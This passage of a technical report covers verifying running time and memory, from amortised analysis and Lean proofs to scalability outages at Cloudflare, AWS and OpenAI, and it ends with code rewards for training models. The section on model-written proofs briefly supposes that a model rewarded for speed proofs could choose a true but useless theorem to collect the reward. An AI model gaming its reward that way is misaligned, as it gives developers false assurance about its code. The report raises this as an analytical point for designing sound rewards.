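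Another option is a weaker programming language. Ben-Amram, Jones and Kristiansen (2008) defined one in which every loop has a maximum number of rounds, fixed when the loop starts, and any branch may go either way regardless of the data. An algorithm can always decide correctly whether the running time of a program in this language grows polynomially. P cannot be written in it, because P has to test whether M has finished. But when someone uses the language to model real code, the algorithm still counts slow branches that the code never runs.

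The programmer can also supply a proof. Checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical, even when no algorithm could reliably find it.

### Potential functions

Many programs are fast overall although some of their operations are slow. Multiplying the time of the slowest operation by the number of operations then gives a bound too high to be useful. Amortised analysis, which Robert Tarjan set out in 1985, avoids this by counting a little extra time for each fast operation and using the surplus to cover the slow ones. A *potential function* assigns each state of the data a number that represents the surplus so far. An operation's amortised time is its actual time plus the change in potential. If the potential starts at zero and never becomes negative, the total amortised time is at least the total actual time.

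A queue can be made of two lists. New items go on the back list, and items leave from the front list. When the front list is empty, the program moves everything across from the back list, one item per step, which reverses the order so that the oldest item leaves first. The potential here is the number of items on the back list. The table shows three additions and three removals.

| Operation | Steps taken | Potential afterwards | Change in potential | Amortised cost |
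|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Add B | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| Add C | 1 | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| Remove A | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | | | 9 |

The first removal takes four steps because it moves three items and then removes one. The analysis already counted those moves when the items were added, so every addition counts as two steps and every removal as one, however long the queue gets. Adding and removing 100,000 items therefore takes at most 300,000 steps. Without the potential, the best simple argument limits each removal to 100,001 steps and the total to about 10 billion.

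An amortised bound doesn't limit any single operation. If 100,000 items are waiting, the next removal may take 100,001 steps, and the user who triggers it has to wait. The bound also assumes that the time saved on earlier quick operations offsets a slow one only once. If a program keeps a copy of the queue from just before the slow removal and repeats that removal on the copy, each repeat takes the full number of steps. An automated analysis has to track such copies.

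Resource Aware ML (RAML) automates this reasoning for programs in OCaml, a functional programming language. It builds on work by Hofmann and Jost (2003), who used the method to bound memory. RAML gives each list a potential with unknown coefficients, such as one amount per item and another per pair of items. Each operation in the code adds an inequality requiring the potential to cover the resources that operation uses. A linear-programming solver then looks for the smallest coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities.

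The quadratic duplicate finder from the first section shows why pairs are useful. A list of five items contains ten pairs. When the program takes off the first item, it removes four of those pairs, one for each comparison between that item and the other four. The remaining four items form six pairs, which cover the later comparisons in the same way. One unit per pair is therefore enough, and the tool gets a bound of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons without running the program.

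Hoffmann, Das and Weng (2017) tried RAML on OCaml's standard list library, and it found bounds for 47 of the 51 functions. The other four relied on a merge sort whose stopping condition used an arithmetic operation that RAML didn't support. Short list functions suit RAML well, so coverage of ordinary application code would probably be much lower.

RAML's bounds are polynomials, so the tightest bound it can give an n log n sort is quadratic. For 100,000 items, a sort that takes 17 milliseconds would get a bound of 100 seconds, and a verifier with a two-second limit would wrongly reject it. Later researchers have extended the method to logarithmic bounds, including for some self-adjusting trees.

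### Time credits

A person can often prove a bound that an automatic tool misses. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of such a proof, and *time credits* are a way to represent potential in it. Each credit allows one step, such as a function call. A function's specification states how many credits its caller must supply. The rules forbid creating or copying credits, so a proof that uses the same credit twice fails. In the queue above, adding an item takes two credits. One is used for the addition, and the other stays with the item until the program moves it.

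Charguéraud and Pottier (2015) used time credits to verify an OCaml implementation of union-find, which keeps track of which items belong to the same group. Its amortised time per operation grows with the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any input that could fit in a computer, so no timing experiment could distinguish that growth from a constant. The same proof shows that the answers are correct.

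Informal arguments about growth rates are easier to get wrong than they seem, as Guéneau, Charguéraud and Pottier (2018) point out. For example, a flawed induction can appear to show that counting down from n to zero takes constant time. Counting down from zero takes O(1) time, and if counting down from n − 1 takes O(1), then counting down from n takes one more step, which is still O(1). The error is that the constant hidden by the O(1) grows by one at each stage. A proof in terms of credits has to name one cost function, such as n + 1, before its growth can be analyzed, which prevents this mistake.

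These proofs count steps in a model of the program, but resource limits are usually set in seconds. Haslbeck and Lammich (2021) narrowed this gap by carrying the time bound for a sorting routine down to LLVM code, the low-level form from which many compilers produce machine instructions. Even then, the time per instruction depends so much on the processor's cache that a proved step count can guarantee a time only with a large safety margin.

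Memory differs from time because a program can free it and use it again. Copying a list of n items takes n new cells if the original stays in place, but hardly any if the program frees each old cell as it goes. An analysis of memory therefore returns credits when the program frees something, and bounds peak memory use. Garbage collection makes this harder because the program doesn't free memory explicitly. The stack, which holds data for unfinished function calls, is easier to analyze. Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014) derived stack bounds for C programs and used a verified compiler to translate them into bounds on the compiled code, which exceeded measured use by only a few bytes.

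### Cost analysis during code review

Infer, Meta's open-source static analyser, gives up some certainty to handle large codebases without written proofs. Its cost analysis works out a formula for each function in terms of the sizes of its inputs. To bound the number of iterations of a loop, it estimates how many values the variables that control the loop's exit can take. A loop whose counter runs from 0 to n has at most n + 1 iterations, because if the counter returned to an earlier value with everything else unchanged, the loop would never stop.

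Estimating the range of each variable separately can give a bound that is far too high. Suppose a loop moves one marker up from the start of a list and another down from the end until they meet. With 1,000 items, it takes about 500 rounds. But each marker could be in any of 1,000 places, so the ranges alone allow a million combinations, which makes the linear loop look quadratic. Infer also doesn't handle recursion, and it needs models of the library functions that a program calls.

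Infer can report slowdowns without anyone having to choose a time limit. When a programmer changes a function, the tool compares the formulas for its running time before and after and reports an increase in degree, for instance from linear to quadratic. That happens when someone calls a linear function inside a linear loop, which can look harmless because the two loops may be in different files. The programmer sees the report during review, while the change is still fresh in mind.

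This rule misses a change that makes a linear loop a hundred times slower. It also flags a new quadratic loop that will never handle more than 100 items, as in Apache's routine for joining headers. If the code was slow from the start, the rule has nothing to compare it with. A verifier of newly written programs, such as those a model produces in training, would have to compare the formula with a stated bound instead.

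### Regular expressions

Basic regular expressions are much simpler than general programs, so for the plain backtracking engines in the first section, a tool can decide how fast the worst-case matching time grows with the length of the text. The tool turns the pattern into a graph of positions, with an arrow wherever reading a character can take the engine from one position to another. It then looks for ambiguity, meaning several routes through the graph that read the same text.

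Cloudflare's pattern began with two parts that could each match anything. On any ordinary character, the engine can stay in the first part, cross to the second, or stay in the second. This loop-cross-loop structure indicates polynomial growth in the number of possible routes. If one position has two different routes back to itself that read the same text, each repetition of that text doubles the number of routes, so growth is exponential. Weber and Seidl (1991) showed that an algorithm can find both structures in polynomial time, without trying any texts.

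The warning may still be false, because the engine explores all the routes only if the match eventually fails, and some patterns never fail once they have got that far. Some engines also have defences that the graph leaves out. The tool can also miss dangerous patterns, because many patterns use features that the graph can't represent, such as a reference back to the text an earlier part matched.

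A dangerous pattern is harmless if nobody outside the program can choose the text it is matched against. Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues (2017) therefore analyzed both the patterns and the surrounding program, tracing whether text from a user can reach a dangerous pattern and how long that text can be. Their tool found 41 exploitable vulnerabilities in Java web applications. To filter out false alarms, Davis, Coghlan and colleagues (2018) instead ran existing detectors on patterns from two large collections of JavaScript and Python packages, then timed the suspect patterns on real engines. Thousands of patterns, found in more than 10,000 packages, slowed down as predicted. Combining static analysis with timing makes sense because static analysis finds patterns that random tests would miss, and timing shows that the slowdown is real.

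### The crash in TimSort

TimSort is the sorting method behind Python's standard sort and Java's sort for lists of objects. In *OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), de Gouw, Rot and colleagues tried to prove that the Java version never crashes. They used KeY, a Java verification tool that treats inputs as unknowns, as Badger does. Unlike Badger, KeY can cover any number of loop iterations at once if the user supplies an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every iteration. They could not prove the invariant that TimSort relied on, because it was false.

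TimSort cuts a list into sorted stretches called runs and merges them, keeping the lengths of the unmerged runs on a stack. Each length was supposed to be greater than the one above it and greater than the sum of the two above it. If this always held, the lengths would grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the top of the stack down, so a short stack would be enough. Java's programmers gave it 40 places for the largest arrays.

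After adding a run, the program checked the invariant only near the top of the stack. De Gouw and colleagues show how this goes wrong with five runs:

1. The stack holds runs of length 120, 80, 25 and 20, and the program adds one of length 30.
2. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the invariant fails, and the program merges the 25 and the 20. The stack is now 120, 80, 45, 30.
3. The program checks the top again. Since 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, it stops.
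4. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false further down, where the program doesn't look.

One such violation is harmless, but enough of them let the stack hold more runs than its designers planned for, and eventually the program tries to write to a 41st place. De Gouw and colleagues constructed an array of 67,108,864 (2²⁶) elements that triggers this. The references take about 270 megabytes at four bytes each, so an ordinary laptop can run the example.

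Large random tests would not have exposed the crash. Random data has almost no long runs, so TimSort builds runs of nearly equal length, and at this size the stack should stay little more than half full. The crash occurs only when an input of this size also produces a specific sequence of run lengths, which de Gouw and colleagues found by working backwards from the failed proof.

Their fix was to check one position deeper in the stack, which restored the invariant that the size calculation depended on. They proved with KeY that the corrected version doesn't crash. Python adopted this fix, although its stack was so large that no existing computer could have held an array that overflowed it. Java's maintainers instead enlarged the stack from 40 places to 49. Three years later, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) proved that TimSort takes O(n log n) time, and found that Java's enlarged stack could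 still overflow on larger or more unusual inputs. Java then added the deeper check too.

### Running-time proofs written by models

KeY's users needed expert knowledge and a lot of patience, which is the usual objection to proofs as verifiers. Language models may change that, since they now write long proofs for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The most prominent examples of such proofs about running time appeared in October 2026.

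They concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound on the number of steps as a polynomial factor times 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The quantity multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c.

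The theorem that Lean checked differs slightly from the printed one. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), it covers exact counting of the settings that obey all the rules, for a fixed maximum number of switches per rule and a standard encoding. The running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input times 2^(O(n(log log n)² / √log n)), and memory use is at most polynomial. The square on log log n makes this bound weaker than the printed one, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement separately and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

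That check matters because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes its theorem, not that the theorem is the one people care about. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models judged whether the formal proof matched the published version, and no mechanical check did so. A developer who rewarded a model for proving that its programs are fast would face the same issue on a small scale. If the model could choose the statement, it could prove something true but useless, such as a bound for lists of at most ten items. The developer would have to set the statement and leave the model only the proof.

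Claims about running time are also awkward to state in Lean. In Lean's logic, two functions that always return the same values are equal, so a slow sort and a fast sort are the same function and neither has a running time. To state such a claim, a user has to describe a machine explicitly and count its steps. Xue (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether there was an easy way to prove how long a Lean function runs.

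In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives an example of how much work it takes to formalise a proof about running time. One classic proof needs the fact that a machine can combine some strings bit by bit, run a known polynomial-time test on each result, and report whether any test succeeds, all in polynomial time. This is so obvious on paper that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account, but formalising it for a Turing machine is very complicated. Before publishing, he added that OpenAI had just released a Lean proof of a much harder result of this type, so readers could perhaps ignore his post.

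Shared libraries reduce the work for later proofs. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists Complexitylib, which includes a machine that can simulate any other, with an explicit bound on how much slower the simulation is. A proof of a lower bound can also show that an algorithm is slow at every large problem size, whereas a witness shows this at only one. Bernstein (2026) points to a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that an algorithm for a problem relevant to quantum attacks on encryption has a ratio of cost to success probability of at least 2^(n/9).

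All these proofs concern algorithms on mathematical machines. A code reward would need a proof about the actual program the model wrote, in a language such as Python or C++. That proof would require a trusted account of how much time and memory each operation in the language uses.

### When a better growth rate starts to matter

Neither a scale-dependent failure nor an improvement in growth rate shows up at small sizes. The October results are extreme examples of such improvements. Even if the constant hidden in the O of OpenAI's formally checked bound were 1, the bound would stay below 2ⁿ only beyond about 10^2390 switches. This estimate ignores polynomial factors and uses natural logarithms as OpenAI's paper does.

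*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) does this calculation for the printed bound with several possible constants, since OpenAI's paper gives none. It then traces the real constants through the proof for inputs with a bounded number of rules per switch. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) makes similar estimates for Anthropic's algorithm and lowers them by improving the analysis and parts of the construction.

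| Bound | Compared with | Faster only above |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hidden constant of 2 | Trying every setting | 10^32 switches |
| OpenAI, hidden constant of 3 | Trying every setting | 10^126 switches |
| OpenAI, constants from the proof | Trying every setting | About 2^(10⁹) switches and rules |
| Anthropic, as written, one rule per switch | Best known algorithms | 2^33,858 rules |
| Anthropic, improved, one rule per switch | Best known algorithms | 2^420 rules |

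The number 2^420 is about 10^126, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved, under a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, whatever its constants.

A loose bound can make a fast algorithm look slow, so these figures alone don't show how the algorithms would behave. Szeider settled this for OpenAI's algorithm by looking at what it does. It tries all the settings on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules, so the proof, though correct about growth, is irrelevant to any input that a computer could store.

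A smaller exponent can also make little difference. One benchmark task in the previous section asked whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM. The faster program went through the pairs, which takes on the order of n² steps, and for decades researchers improved on that only by small factors. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) time. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the original version of the algorithm and verified the paper's main results in Lean.

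For a billion numbers, n² steps would take about 317 years at 100 million steps a second. Dividing by n^0.0008 saves 1.6% of that, or about five years, if the hidden constants are equal. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10^376 numbers. The constants are not equal, however, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the new algorithms' constants enormous. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026) has since lowered the exponent to 1.9945, which would save about 11% at a billion numbers. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a different algorithm that uses random choices and avoids the first one's matrix methods.

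Programs for 3SUM can be much faster than the pair-by-pair method, contrary to what the old hypothesis implied. But there is no reason to tighten the time limit in a contest that gives programs 2,000 numbers and two seconds. The pair-by-pair program takes 0.02 seconds on such a list and remains the sensible reference solution.

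## Failures that depend on duration, data volume or number of machines

A server can pass every single-request test and still fail. It runs for months, stores a growing amount of data, and exchanges messages with other machines. Any of these can push it past a limit that no single request would reach.

*Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) collected 444 faults of this kind from ten open-source systems that store or process data on many machines. The table shows what had to grow before each fault appeared.

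| What had to grow | Examples | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Tables, files, or their sizes | 176 |
| Load | Requests, jobs | 154 |
| Cluster | Machines working together | 98 |
| Failures | Machines down at the same time | 16 |

Fewer than a quarter of the faults depend on the number of machines, so a test with many machines and little data would miss most of them. Eight people spent over a year searching for the reports, because 78% of the ones they chose contained none of the obvious keywords, such as "scale" or "out of memory".

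### Leaks and long runs

A memory leak occurs when a program doesn't release memory that it no longer needs. Suppose a server leaks one kilobyte per request and handles 100 requests a second. A ten-second test leaks one megabyte, which nobody would notice, but the server uses up 16 GB in about 44 hours. Running ten thousand short tests doesn't help if each one restarts the program, because the operating system reclaims the memory when a run ends.

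Memory use can also grow without a leak. Cassandra, a database that runs on many machines, once kept outgoing responses in a queue with no maximum length. If each second 1,000 responses join such a queue and 990 leave, 100 are waiting after ten seconds and 36,000 after an hour. At 100 kilobytes each, those 36,000 responses take up 3.6 GB of memory, even though every response so far has been correct.

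A long-run test keeps one copy of the program working for hours or days and records its memory use. The tester doesn't have to wait for a crash, since the leaking server loses 360 MB in the first hour. But memory use also rises while a program fills a cache, so the test has to last long enough to show whether the growth levels off.

The test also has to include whatever triggers the leak. In October 2012, a reporting program on some storage servers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, kept trying to contact a failed data-collection server and slowly used up memory. A test of any length would have missed this leak if the collection server was working throughout. AWS monitored each server's total memory use, but no alarm went off. Total use normally varied a lot, so an alarm on the reporting program's memory use alone might have worked better.

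Zhu and colleagues count 64 leaks of memory, storage or operating-system resources among their 444 faults. In the one they describe in detail, HDFS, a file system that spreads its data over many machines, opened a connection for each request but did not close it if creating a file failed. A long-run test in which every request succeeds would not trigger this leak.

### Numbers that overflow

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating on the rest. Most programs find the middle by adding the lowest and highest remaining positions and dividing by two. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explains why this fails on lists of roughly a billion items. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number.

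In a list of 1.5 billion items, numbered from zero, a binary search first checks position 749,999,999. If the item is in the upper half, the program next adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999 to find the new middle. The sum exceeds the integer limit, so the program computes a negative position and crashes. If the item is in the lower half, every later sum stays below the limit and the search succeeds. Even a test on a list this large could therefore miss the bug if it looked for an item in the lower half.

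Bloch wrote the version in Java's standard library, where the fault went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. A textbook version by Jon Bentley had the same fault, although Bentley had proved it correct and tested it. In his proof, Bentley assumed that the line computes an average, which is true of mathematical integers but not of integers with a maximum. Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. In this case, a proof that modelled Java's integers would have exposed the fault, whereas tests of the sizes that were practical in the 1980s could not. The repair was also hard to get right, since Bloch's first suggestion for C relied on behaviour that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

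Testers can also trigger a failure like this with small inputs by lowering the limit. If a version of the program uses 8-bit integers, whose maximum value is 127, the sum overflows on a list of only 65 items. A tester can then search for every item in a list of each length up to 127, which takes 8,128 searches.

Testing with a lowered limit works only if the tester knows that the limit exists and can change it. It also doesn't show whether real use will ever reach the limit. Zhu and colleagues describe a fault in Storm, a system for processing streams of data. Storm identified its workers by 16-bit numbers, which capped a deployment at about 32,000 workers. A test with shorter numbers would have shown what happens when they run out, but not whether 32,000 is too few, which depends on how large a deployment someone wants to build.

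### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019 because a configuration file outgrew a fixed limit. The file listed the features (traits of a web request) that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether the request comes from a bot. The model used about 60 features, and the proxy, the program that carries customers' traffic, reserved memory for up to 200.

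Cloudflare (2025) traces the growth to a database query. Every five minutes, a query listed the columns of a certain table, and another program turned the list into the file. The query didn't specify which database to look in, which was harmless while its account could see only one. At 11:05 UTC, engineers made a second database visible, and the query began to return columns from both. The resulting file had more than 200 features. (Cloudflare says that the change more than doubled the number of features, but going from 60 to 200 is more than a tripling.)

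The newer version of the proxy had no code to recover when the file exceeded the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have blocked people too. Errors began at about 11:20. Engineers restored an earlier file, and traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30. All systems were normal by 17:06.

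The limit was reasonable because it kept the proxy's memory use under control. Counting the features before publishing the file would have caught the problem, and so would loading the file on one machine first. A test that gave the proxy 201 features would have exposed the crash earlier, even if nobody had foreseen the database change. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files that users supply, and to review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

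### The Kinesis outage of November 2020

Kinesis is an Amazon service that collects and delivers streams of data. Its front-end servers pass each request to the right back-end machines. In 2020, each front-end server ran one operating-system thread (a sequence of instructions that the system schedules independently) for every other front-end server, so each server in a fleet of N needed N − 1 of these threads.

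According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), engineers finished adding relatively few servers at 3:47 a.m. Pacific time on 25 November. The existing servers took up to an hour to detect the new ones and start threads for them. The extra threads pushed every server in the fleet over the operating system's thread limit, so the servers could no longer build the table they needed to direct requests.

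The first alarms went off at 5:15 a.m. Engineers suspected the new servers, but some errors seemed unrelated to them, and for a while a memory shortage seemed the most likely cause. They confirmed the actual cause at 9:39 a.m. They could restart only a few hundred of the fleet's many thousands of servers an hour, so Kinesis did not fully recover until 10:23 p.m., 17 hours after the first alarm.

AWS doesn't say what the limit was. Suppose it was 10,000 threads per server, and each server needed 500 for other work. A fleet of 9,501 servers would run normally, and adding one more would break all of them. A test with ten servers wouldn't come near the limit, but it would show that each added server makes every other server use one more thread. An engineer could multiply that by the planned size of the fleet and compare the result with the limit.

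An alarm on the number of threads would also have given warning as the fleet grew, and AWS said it was adding one. It planned to use fewer, larger servers and to speed up work on dividing the fleet into cells, which are separate groups of machines that each stay within a size AWS has already tested.

Some other services failed because the outage lasted so long. Lambda, which runs customers' code, sends measurements to a monitoring service that relied on Kinesis. When Lambda couldn't deliver them, it stored them in memory. After about an hour, the stored data left too little memory for the customers' code, and errors increased. A test that interrupted the monitoring service for only a minute would have missed this failure.

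In an outage at OpenAI in December 2024, the load probably grew even faster. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2024), a new monitoring service made every machine in a cluster run operations "whose cost scaled with the size of the cluster". If the load from each operation is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster 100 times larger than a test cluster has 10,000 times the load. OpenAI had tried the change on a test cluster and seen no problems, because only clusters above a certain size failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) describes this sort of overload as extremely common in outages.

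### Bugs that 100 machines don't reveal

The most direct check is to test on as many machines as the largest customer uses, but few developers can afford to. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) quotes a developer of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, who said a thousand-machine test cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour. The paper covers 38 bugs reported from large deployments of seven systems. They took a month to fix on average and up to five months, partly because the developers often had no cluster large enough to reproduce them.

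Cassandra repeatedly had a problem that developers call flapping, in which its machines, called nodes, mark healthy nodes as dead and then alive again. Nodes exchange status messages every second, and a node marks another as dead if it hears nothing new about it for too long. In one bug, these messages were held up by a calculation that runs when a node leaves the cluster, which works out which nodes store which data. The calculation originally took on the order of N³ log³ N steps for N nodes and a fixed number of changes, so going from 128 nodes to 256 made it about 12 times longer. In experiments by Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, this bug caused no visible flapping at 128 nodes but did at 256.

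Cassandra's developers made the calculation faster, but flapping returned when they added a feature that divided each node into as many as 256 virtual ones, which made the calculation much larger. A later, redesigned version ran the calculation alongside the message handling, but the calculation locked data that the message handling also needed, and flapping returned again. The developers had chosen the messaging method because it was known to scale well. An analysis of the design would not have predicted the flapping, because the mathematical model behind the method left out the time that nodes spend processing each message.

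### Emulating a cluster on one computer

In *ScaleCheck*, Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) describe a way to run a large cluster on a single 16-core computer. Of the 55 bugs they studied, 52 came from loops over data that grows with the system. Their tool therefore starts with a small cluster, adds nodes one at a time up to about 30, and records which collections of data grow. It then searches the code for loops over those collections. It found 131 such loops in Cassandra and 92 in HDFS. A developer picks a suspicious loop, writes a workload that exercises it, and runs that workload on an emulated cluster of realistic size.

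Fitting hundreds of nodes on one computer is difficult because they compete for its processor. With 50 ordinary copies of Cassandra, events ran too late for the results to be realistic. Stuardo and colleagues raised the limit to about 130 nodes by running them all as one program, bypassing the operating system's network code, and sharing threads between nodes.

To get to 512, they replaced heavy calculations with pauses. A slow first run records each calculation's input, output and duration. In later runs, the node waits for the recorded time and then uses the recorded output. Waiting takes almost no processor time, so the nodes no longer slow each other down.

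For one Cassandra bug, a real deployment of 256 nodes flapped about 2,000 times. The emulated cluster flapped 21,000 times without the pauses, but with them its count stayed close to the real cluster's at every size from 32 to 512 nodes. Even the "real" deployments used at most 128 machines, with up to eight nodes on each. Stuardo and colleagues consider sharing machines acceptable because each node kept at most two of a machine's 16 cores busy.

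ScaleCheck reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones. The new bug in Cassandra appeared only at 512 nodes, where removing a single node caused almost 100,000 flaps. The other three could freeze HDFS's central server, and HDFS's developers had already spent four weeks looking for one of them. Because someone has to write each workload by hand, Stuardo and colleagues had tested only 57 of the 131 loops in Cassandra and 64 of the 92 in HDFS.

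Emulation can also remove the cause of a failure. Like the Kinesis servers, each Cassandra node ran a thread for every other node. These threads were one of the obstacles to fitting more nodes on the computer, so ScaleCheck shares a few threads among all the nodes. An emulation of Kinesis built this way could have missed the thread limit. The recorded calculations also restrict later runs to one order of messages, so a bug that needs a different order won't appear.

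Exalt, an emulator that records the size of stored data but discards the contents, can fit 100 HDFS storage nodes on one machine. It tests the central server well but may miss faults in the storage nodes. DieCast slows each emulated machine's clock so that every machine appears to run at full speed, but a test with 500 nodes would take 500 times as long.

In *Evaluating Scalability Bottlenecks by Workload Extrapolation*, Shi, Gan and Wang record the work that reaches one node in small clusters, estimate the work it would receive in a large cluster, and test that node alone under the estimated load. This assumes that a large cluster mostly behaves like a small one, so it can miss behaviour that begins only above some threshold.

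### Looking for warning signs at small scale

Zhu and colleagues' tool, ScaleLens, doesn't need to reproduce the failure. A script gradually increases something, such as the number of tables in a database, while the tool counts how often each loop and method runs. The tool then checks whether the code whose counts rise with scale also does something risky, such as holding a lock that other parts of the system need or storing data without a limit.

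ScaleLens identified both the growing code and the risk in 36 of 55 known faults in Cassandra, HDFS and Ignite, another database. ScaleCheck's loop finder found the growing code in only 9. The 55 exclude leaks, overflows, wasteful data structures and timing errors between threads, which ScaleLens doesn't look for and which make up a third of the 444 faults. Going by the published results for each fault, ScaleLens was weakest where a long-lived queue or cache grows without limit, and these faults are also the most likely to need a long run before they cause trouble. It fully identified 7 of those 16 faults, compared with 29 of the other 39.

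In recent versions of the three systems, ScaleLens flagged 334 pieces of code. Zhu and colleagues set aside 35 that convert data for storage or transmission, which they consider largely unavoidable work, and judged the rest to be problems. They had reported 27 to the developers, who had confirmed 5, were looking into 4 and had rejected none. Probably well under 334 would ever cause an outage, because code whose running time grows in proportion to the data may still be fast enough at any size people use.

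### Gradual release and monitoring

Many companies release a change to a few machines first and continue only if those machines stay healthy. This tests the real program with real users and data, which an emulation can only approximate. However, some users may experience the failure.

Releasing a change in stages catches a failure only if the failure appears before the release is complete. At OpenAI, each machine kept a temporary copy of the network addresses of other services, so it could still reach them for a while after the system supplying the addresses failed. By the time the failures became visible, OpenAI had begun rolling out the change to all its clusters. In the 2020 Kinesis outage, the first alarm came 88 minutes after the last new server was added.

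A gradual release also has to include everything that the change affects. In November 2025, Cloudflare was updating its database step by step, but the file that the database produced still went to the whole network within minutes. The gradual update made the cause of the outage harder to find, because only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers initially suspected an attack.

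Even months of successful use may not expose a system to the workload that makes it fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) describes a new system for managing the machines in each Kinesis cell. The system passed extensive load tests and ran in many cells for months. On 30 July 2024, it failed in a cell that had an unusually large number of shards (portions of a data stream) with very little data in each.

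The system distributed shards mainly by how much data they carried, so a few machines received huge numbers of nearly idle shards. Each machine regularly sent a status message describing every shard it held, and these messages became too large to process in time. The system then classified healthy machines as failed and moved their shards elsewhere. These moves overloaded another component, and the service was degraded for almost seven hours.

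This failure came from growth in the number of shards per machine, so a load test that only increased the volume of data would have missed it. A test with many idle shards or an alarm on the size of the status messages could have caught it. The division into cells limited the damage, and AWS reports that all other cells kept working normally. CSnake, a tool presented by Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), deliberately causes faults during testing to find self-sustaining chains of failures before users encounter them.

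### Code rewards

No published code reward appears to test for leaks, failures in long runs or exhausted resources. This is based on a non-exhaustive search of preprints from June 2025 onwards.

The time available for each test is one likely reason. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it. The method stops every run after ten seconds so that slow programs don't hold up training. In ten seconds, the leaking server described above would lose one megabyte. ScaleCheck's cluster emulations for its ten known bugs took between one minute and 22 hours. A test with an artificially lowered limit could finish in ten seconds, but someone would first have to know which limit to lower.
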